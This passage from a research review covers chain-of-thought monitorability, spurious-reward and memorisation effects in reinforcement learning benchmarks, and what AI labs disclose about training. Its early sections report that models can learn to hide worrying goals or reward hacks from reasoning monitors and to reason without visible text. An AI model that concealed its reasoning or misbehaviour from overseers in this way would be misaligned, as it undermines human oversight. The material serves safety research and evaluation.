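OpenAI therefore compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran separate experiments on graded reasoning. All but one applied pressure to more samples than the training of any released model had, and the properties OpenAI checked didn't change substantially.

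Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. If two differently worded graders would disagree on 3% of rollouts anyway, a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed.

The damage could also be limited to one rare subject. In Redwood's hypothetical case, the model mentions a worrying goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, or 15 per million in the whole run, and the grader marks down only those. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

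OpenAI didn't publish the size of the run. Redwood guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 1.5% of that would be 150 billion. R1-Zero would have had to average about 28,000 tokens per rollout to generate that many in its entire run. So a small percentage of a frontier run can be more reinforcement learning than most studies of this problem have used.

### Models that need less written reasoning

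Not grading the reasoning doesn't protect it from other changes. In late 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale tested. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were bad at following instructions to control what their reasoning contained, which suggested they would also struggle to hide things from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but further training reduced it. In one reinforcement learning run with Olmo 3, it fell by more than a factor of ten.

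By November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the data and the reward, but the March result is no longer grounds for general reassurance. Cheng also points to Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception that researchers had missed. It had stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, but the benchmark that measures this control didn't exist when Google released the model.

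The November study also measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. This ability improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning less uncertainty about the next token. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, and a side effect is that the models become harder to monitor. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

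AISI's tests support that conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in December 2026 that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was tested without written working and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in normal use.

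OpenAI also saw a decline in its own tests. The system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Grading the reasoning can still do harm. A model that can do more without writing it down has less need to mention a shortcut, so even a small penalty for mentioning one may remove it from the text.

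### What a report needs to disclose

A lab's statement that it doesn't train on the chain of thought is too vague to check. Readers need to know which graders could see the reasoning, at which stages, and whether the lab searched its training records for mistakes. They also need to know about any language rewards, length penalties and SFT on older models' reasoning, since a lab can use all of these and still say that no grader judged the text.

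A percentage of affected rollouts is hard to interpret without the total number of rollouts and an estimate of how much the reasoning changed the rewards. Redwood suggests a useful measure of that change, which is the average difference between rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Labs treat the size of their runs as commercially sensitive, but an outside reviewer could check the number in confidence.

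Labs should report monitorability scores for checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, using the same monitor and reasoning effort. Guan and colleagues have released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its score, so other labs could report comparable results. Labs should also report separate tests for rare but serious statements, which an average score can miss.

Readers also need a measure of what the model can do without visible reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) calls on all frontier labs to publish how this ability changes with base-model perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Redwood Research (2026) asks companies to report regularly how far their architectures allow reasoning that never appears as text, and to have outsiders verify those reports.

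## Testing whether a reported gain is real

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may not reason any better. The higher score may be due to chance, or the researchers may have tested the starting model badly and made its score too low. The test problems may also have been in the pretraining data. Even when the gain is real, the model can become more reliable on some problems while losing the ability to solve others that it used to solve occasionally.

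### How far scores move by chance

The AIME has two 15-question papers a year, so a benchmark that uses one year's questions has 30, each worth 3.3 points. If a model answers $n$ questions once each with accuracy $p$, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

On a 30-question benchmark, the score of a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 9.1 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 13 points, so a ten-point lead from one run of each is weak evidence that one model is better. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, the standard error of a single model's score at the same accuracy is 2.2 points.

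Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the problem directly in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 random seeds each. (A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices.) They also varied settings that papers often leave out:

| Factor | What they changed | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|
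| Random seed | 20 seeds per model | 15 points on AIME 2024 |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | Two popular programs | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

Temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens, and top-p restricts the choice to the most probable ones. The hardware differences appeared even in scores averaged over several seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues say the software effect is generally one or two points, but they compared only two models. One model scored the same in both programs, and the other scored 22.2% in one program and 17.7% in the other.

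Averaging over ten seeds removed most of the random variation, and ten is the proposed minimum for small benchmarks. The standard deviation across seeds shows whether a gain could be luck. For example, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the standard error of its ten-run average is $4.8/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.5. DeepScaleR, a version with further reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0% with a standard error of 2.1. Its lead over the distilled model is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, so it is unlikely to be luck. Another version, Open-RS2, led the distilled model by 2.6 points with a standard error of 2.9, which could easily be luck.

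Even with more evaluation seeds, AIME has only 30 questions, and a different 30 might favour the other model. Repeated tests of one finished model also don't show how much training runs vary. The three identical ScaleRL runs had slightly different ceilings, even though their validation set was far larger than AIME. If a paper has only one training run per method, readers can't tell whether a gain came from the method or from chance variation between runs.

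### What survived a retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues then put published models through one standard evaluation, with ten seeds for the small benchmarks and three for the larger ones. These are some of their results, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
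| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
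| Qwen2.5-7B | Starting model | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. Among the models that started from R1-Distill, Hochlehnert and colleagues count only DeepScaleR as a robust success. FastCuRL comes close, with a lead of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 and a standard error of about 2.

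Reinforcement learning on pretrained Qwen models produced larger gains, especially on MATH-500. But Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9% on that benchmark, more than either trained model in the table. Open Reasoner Zero was the exception, beating Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of the six benchmarks. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained seven to ten points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the older test.

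They also conclude that SFT on reasoning traces generalises better than reinforcement learning. The comparison is not quite fair, because several of the SFT models were trained on traces from R1, a far stronger model. SFT models can overfit too. OpenThinker2 scored higher than the original OpenThinker on AIME 2024 (53.0% against 30.5%) but lower on MATH-500 (81.6% against 88.3%), a benchmark that OpenThinker2's developers hadn't reported.

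Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend that future papers publish their code, prompts and model outputs, along with a software container that lets others run the same evaluation with the same programs. They ask for the mean and standard deviation over at least ten seeds on small tests, a generous token limit, the right prompt template for each model, and an answer checker that recognises equivalent expressions. They also recommend tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model. This is sensible if the tuning uses problems that aren't in the test, because picking the best of 11 temperatures on the same 30 test questions would partly select for luck.

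### Giving the starting model a fair test

A gain is the difference between two scores, so a baseline ten points too low inflates it just as much as a final score ten points too high. Pretrained models are easy to underrate because they haven't learned the format the test expects. Suppose a model works out the right answer 65% of the time but puts it in the required box in only three-quarters of those cases. It will score 49%, and training that teaches it only to use the box will add 16 points.

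An unsuitable prompt can also make a gain look larger than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, the markers that label each turn of a conversation, substantially lowered the scores of Qwen2.5's pretrained models, which had never trained on conversations in that format. When the baseline was the best score without the template before reinforcement learning, much of the apparent gain from that training turned out to be recovery from the bad prompt. Instruction-tuned models, by contrast, do worse without their template. A low token limit also lowers the scores of models that give needlessly long answers.

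Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with Qwen's official scores and those from *A Sober Look*. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was much too low. In several, the trained model scored below a properly tested starting model. Some of the official Qwen scores came from prompts that included worked examples, which many of the papers didn't use. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change to the prompt that requires no training.

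A meaningless prompt can sometimes raise a model's score by an amount that would be worth publishing if it came from reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a piece of irrelevant text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

For a fair comparison, the starting model needs a suitable prompt and the same answer checker and token limit as the trained model. Researchers can also train a control model that is rewarded only for using the right format. If it improves almost as much as the main model, the main model's gain came mostly from learning the format.

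### Scores that rose with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a format reward as one of several controls in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems several times, changing only the reward. One run gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Another rewarded plausible wrong answers. For that run, the researchers had the starting model answer each problem 64 times, kept the problems where its most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

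| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, rewarding answers by coin toss and rewarding wrong answers each added about 10 points, compared with 15 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

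The effect depended heavily on the model. With random and incorrect rewards, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly failed to improve or got worse. Shao and colleagues then tested two published methods on several model families. One used the model's own majority vote as the answer key, and the other trained on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen but usually failed on the other families.

Part of the Qwen gain probably came from a low baseline. The model started at 49.4% in this experiment, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. Measured from the higher baseline, random rewards would have added about 6 points and rewards for correct answers about 14. Even a 6-point gain is strange, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different settings, and Shao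 and colleagues report that their findings held up with other prompts.

### Habits, memory or something else

Rewards assigned by coin toss should have no average effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so upward and downward pushes on a token should cancel out over many updates. In a February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect they observed to clipping, which upsets this balance for probable tokens.

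In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token starts with a probability of 0.85 and the clipping margin is 0.2. Clipping stops further increases above 1.02, which no probability can reach, and further decreases below 0.68. If random updates lower the token's probability below 0.68, only updates that raise it still take effect. A token that starts at 0.5 has reachable limits on both sides, 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping does not bias it upward. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

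For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python. It included code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to more than 95%. Shao and colleagues got much of the benefit without training by making the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

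Without clipping, training with random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Scores rose with some seeds and fell with others. This supports the explanation that clipping caused the earlier gains, but a single lucky run could have suggested the opposite.

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen was mainly recalling test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a later set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and answered only 2% correctly from the partial text. It also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions but none from AIME 2025, which may be why LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025.

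Anyone with a model's weights can run this test, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. It detects only text that the model has memorised word for word, so a model that passes may still have seen a paraphrase or a solution.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, so that Qwen couldn't have seen the problems before. Training with a correct reward steadily improved the model, which eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards produced unstable training and no reliable gain, and rewarding worse answers made performance collapse. The result fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and a habit that helps with MATH-500 might not help with them.

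The two explanations are also compatible. Clipping can make any already probable text more probable, whether it is a habit of writing code or a memorised answer, and Wu and colleagues use the same clipping bias in their explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours the memorisation explanation and searches Qwen's layers for the switch from reasoning to recall.

Other results are harder to explain by memory alone. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen (2026) reports that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone doesn't improve it. Chen also offers a theory of how such rewards can help without contamination. According to Gupta and Joshi, Chen also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping bias too small to act as a training signal. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model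 on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on others.

In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* used random rewards to study checkpoints of OLMo 2. Two checkpoints changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical rollouts and rewards. Training on strings of random tokens also gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded them. A model's response to random rewards therefore depends on what it has already learned and what the prompt brings out. Gupta and Joshi consider the exact mechanism an open question.

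A gain measured only with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 doesn't yet show that a new reward teaches the model anything. More convincing evidence would include results from a second model family, results on problems published after the model's training data ended, and a run with random rewards on the same model. The extra gain over the random-reward run is the best estimate of what the new reward contributed.

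### Reliability and coverage

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.01. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at the fifth attempt. The base model is better for someone who can check 256 answers because it usually solves the second problem at least once, and the trained model never does.

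In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

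They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. A trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model couldn't. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, although that check used only two AIME problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its choices were as varied as the base model's recovered only some of the lost coverage. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1's responses beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1 supplied methods that the smaller model lacked.

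A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem may guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the successful responses to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the base model's coverage didn't come from guessing.

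Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning favours correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, so grading only the final answer can make a base model look better than it is. Checking the reasoning as well can change which model scores higher.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of coverage, but they allowed at most ten attempts. Their numbers fit the pattern quite well. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. For S1.1-7B, which was trained on R1's traces, the lead grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points.

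The paper by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, but its finding is easy to overinterpret. A commenter on the forum thread *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* notes that labs' products usually combine SFT with reinforcement learning, so the finding doesn't apply directly to models such as R1. Most of the mathematics models the team tested were also trained on fairly easy problems from GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

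### When coverage grows

The ProRL paper of 2025 answered that question with a yes. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, prolonged reinforcement learning broadened coverage, mostly on tasks where the base model had rarely succeeded. Cheng and colleagues reported a similar split in October 2026. They sampled 1,024 responses per problem from two base models and from versions that had trained on mathematics problems. These are the scores for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

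| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, trained | Pass@1,024, base | Pass@1,024, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Coverage shrank on most of the mathematics tests, for both Qwen and Gemma, the other model in the study. Qwen's coverage fell by two problems on AIME 2024 and rose by two on AIME 2025, but changes this small aren't strong evidence. The clearest growth was on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection. With 64 attempts, the trained Qwen model solved about as many problems as the base model did with 1,024. Adding coding problems to the training data raised its pass@1,024 further, to 67%. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet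 also grew, from 16% to 30%, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort the base and trained models' responses to 240 questions by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster.

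Those strategies may not be new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 responses will miss it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that changing the probabilities of existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage. Training widens it by making rare but useful strategies common enough to show up, and narrows it by suppressing a strategy that another problem requires. So even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning produced new strategies.

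### What pass@k can and cannot show

High coverage is useful when something can pick out the right answer, as a test suite can for code. A pass@k curve also shows whether training has reduced the variety of a model's answers, which pass@1 does not show.

The curve can't show that a problem is beyond a model. A model that succeeds once in about 350 attempts on average would still fail 1,024 times in a row about 5% of the time. Large values of k also make guessing look like ability. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so someone guessing at random would answer 99% of them correctly at least once within 16 attempts. The base model's perfect score at 1,024 attempts is therefore almost meaningless. Yue and colleagues concede that even a program typing random tokens would eventually write a correct proof.

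Much of the dispute about new abilities stems from the choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve it about 2.5% of the time and the trained model almost always, so coverage would appear to grow. With a million attempts, both would solve it and the gain would disappear. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but for anyone limited to a few attempts, the trained model can do something that the base model can't. A paper that claims new abilities should therefore report the whole curve of coverage against k, ideally on problems that can't realistically be solved by guessing, and check the reasoning behind the rarest successes.

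## Comparing what labs publish

Readers can check a reported gain only if the developer has published enough about how it trained and tested the model. OpenAI published detailed scores for o1 but very little about its training. DeepSeek published most of R1's recipe but only samples of its data. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and checkpoints for Olmo 3. A checklist makes such different disclosures easier to compare.

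### Ten things to look for

| Item | What a useful report gives | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Its name, its earlier training stages and its scores under a suitable prompt | A badly tested baseline inflates the gain |
| Problems | Their number, sources, difficulty filter and overlap with tests | Leaked test questions raise scores without improving reasoning |
| Reward | Every term, its weight and the checker's known errors | The model may learn to exploit a flaw |
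| Algorithm | The full formula, including how it averages over tokens | Averaging affects how long responses grow |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, rollouts per problem, clipping limits and temperature | Two runs of the same algorithm can behave very differently |
| Length limits | The longest response allowed in training and testing, and any penalty | Checkers usually mark truncated answers wrong |
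| Compute | Type of processor and hours for each stage | A gain may come from a bigger budget, not a better method |
| Failed attempts | What the team tried and dropped, and what it cost | The final run can be a small part of the total |
| Evaluation code | Prompts, sampling settings, attempts per question and answer checker | Grading alone can move a score by several points |
| Weights | The final model and checkpoints from between stages | Outsiders can run their own tests |

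Suppose a developer reports that it trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems and that its AIME 2024 score rose by 12 points. Readers would also need to know the number of attempts per question, because with one attempt each, two equally good models could easily differ by 12 points. Another lab would need the problems, clipping limits and maximum response length to repeat the training.

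Labs publish information about their training methods, such as the formula for the reward, and about the effects of training, such as how often the finished model cheats. Both are useful, but another team needs the method to try the training. A long document may contain little about the method.

### Nine developers compared

The next table shows which items each of nine developers has covered best in a recent release. The OpenAI row comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanies the model. The DeepSeek row comes from *DeepSeek-V4*, and the Anthropic row from a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Earlier sections introduced the sources for the other rows.

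| Developer and model | Date | Items covered best | What the developer has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None in detail | The model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, after training on varied, filtered data |
| Anthropic, Claude models | December 2026 | Compute | Training most of its 2026 models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | Reward | In a small test run, letting a grader read the reasoning led the model to mention fewer of its hacks |
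| Meta, Muse Spark | 2026 | Compute | Scores rose in line with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Starting model, algorithm, length limits, weights | Model sizes, training stages, GRPO for the specialists and the formula for merging them |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Training stages | SFT, nine reinforcement learning experts, then distillation |
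| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | None in detail | A high-level account of reinforcement learning, with a fuller report promised |
| MiniMax, M4 | December 2026 | Algorithm, compute | CISPO, 28 specialist domains, 10,000 processors, and a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | Nearly all | Weights, data, code, checkpoints and an account of every stage |

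A lab's openness can change from one release to the next. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3 but has kept those of its top models closed since late 2025, while DeepSeek has stayed fairly open.

The compute figures are hard to compare because each developer measures something different. Anthropic gives a ceiling on the operations used to train most of its models, Meta a rate of improvement, and MiniMax a share of pretraining. Even so, a developer that discloses two basic numbers lets readers estimate a third. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the larger model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

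$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}.$$

That is about a tenth of Anthropic's ceiling. The estimate covers only pretraining and leaves out the computation used to compare each token with earlier ones. But the training section of OpenAI's card for Astra gives neither of the numbers needed for even this rough estimate.

### OpenAI's reports since o1

In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI credited o1's abilities to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and called the training highly data-efficient. It didn't name the algorithm or the starting model, or give the reward formula, number of problems or model size. Its two charts showed that accuracy rose with compute, but the compute axis had no units, so readers couldn't tell how much compute OpenAI had used.

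The announcement covered testing in much more detail. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 samples. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time limit as the human contestants and with 50 submissions per problem.

| How OpenAI chose the submissions | Submissions per problem | Score |
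|---|---|---|
| At random from the model's attempts | 50 | 156 |
| By test results and a learned scoring function | 50 | 213 |
| No selection | 10,000 | 362 |

These results separate the model's skill from the effect of the system around it. Better selection added 57 points without changing the model, and allowing many more submissions raised the score above the gold-medal threshold. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained the scoring function, so outsiders could see how much it helped but couldn't reproduce it.

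OpenAI said more about its safety training. It taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. On one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought. It didn't explain in the announcement why it withheld the training recipe, but competition is a likely reason for that too.

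OpenAI did not say whether it had trained o1 on human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, so outsiders had to guess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought it had. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was not fine-tuned on such examples, later came within two points of o1's December 2024 version on AIME 2024. This shows that a lab could get similar results without that fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1.

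Two years later, OpenAI's description of the method had barely changed from the o1 announcement. The Astra card's section on data and training has three short paragraphs, saying that OpenAI filters its data, partly to reduce personal information, and that reinforcement learning teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. In the PDF version, this section takes up about a page, while the chapters on alignment and monitorability fill about 50.

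Those longer chapters contain new information. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also describes one part of the training fairly clearly. OpenAI trained the model to resist an automated attacker that tried to make it follow malicious instructions hidden in other text. On OpenAI's test, the model's resistance to this kind of attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. For a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, to check that the model's resistance extended beyond familiar attackers.

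According to the card's change log, in September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfigured test, and clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable, because its tests and graders change. Anyone quoting a score should therefore give the date of the card's version, and comparisons should use scores from the same card.

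OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) also has a section called "Model Data and Training", though most of the other sections cover tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Since o1, OpenAI has published far more about how its models behave, but outsiders still can't reproduce the training from its system cards.

### How the R1 paper changed under peer review

DeepSeek released the R1 preprint in January 2025 and the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. After the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek removed some descriptions that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data. It also added training settings, safety tests, checks for leaked test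 questions and a cost figure.

Guo and colleagues give these settings for the three reinforcement learning runs:

| Setting | R1-Zero | R1, first stage | R1, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | Mostly as in the first stage |
| Strength of the reference penalty, $\beta$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | Mostly as in the first stage |
| Clipping margin, $\varepsilon$ | Not given | 10 | Mostly as in the first stage |
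| Sampling temperature | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Steps | 10,400 | Not given | 1,700 |

DeepSeek's clipping margin of 10 is surprisingly large. The usual margin of 0.2 lets a token's probability rise by 20% before clipping takes effect, while a margin of 10 lets it grow elevenfold. DeepSeek says that a low margin excludes too many tokens and makes the model worse, while a high one can make training unstable. ByteDance's DAPO and MiniMax's CISPO, both published in 2025, also address the problem of clipping too many tokens. A team that followed the January preprint with the usual margin would have trained its model noticeably differently.

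DeepSeek also replaced the reference model in the penalty term with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the model drifted over a few hundred steps, but not over the whole run. If someone copying the method kept the original model as the reference, the penalty would hold the policy back more and more as training went on.

The paper still leaves part of the algorithm unclear. Its GRPO formula uses one probability ratio for each whole response and doesn't divide by length, whereas DeepSeek's earlier paper on GRPO used a ratio for each token and did divide by length. The newer formula may be shorthand for the older one, but confirming that would require the training code. The difference matters because Liu and colleagues attributed some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses to dividing by length.

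The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* paper compares GRPO with PPO more carefully. In its test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO when $\lambda$, a setting that affects how PPO estimates advantages, had its usual value of 0.95. With $\lambda$ at 1, PPO nearly caught up, so testing only the default would have made GRPO's advantage look much larger. DeepSeek concludes that GRPO is more practical because it needs less tuning and no value model, which is a more modest claim than that it learns better.

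In the safety tests, DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer when it ran with a separate risk-control system. DeepSeek warns that users can jailbreak R1 and that fine-tuning could remove its protections. The fine-tuning risk is greater for an open-weight model because anyone can download and retrain it, and the risk-control system protects only the services that use it.

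### What the 294,000 dollars covers

The cost table has three lines:

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at two dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

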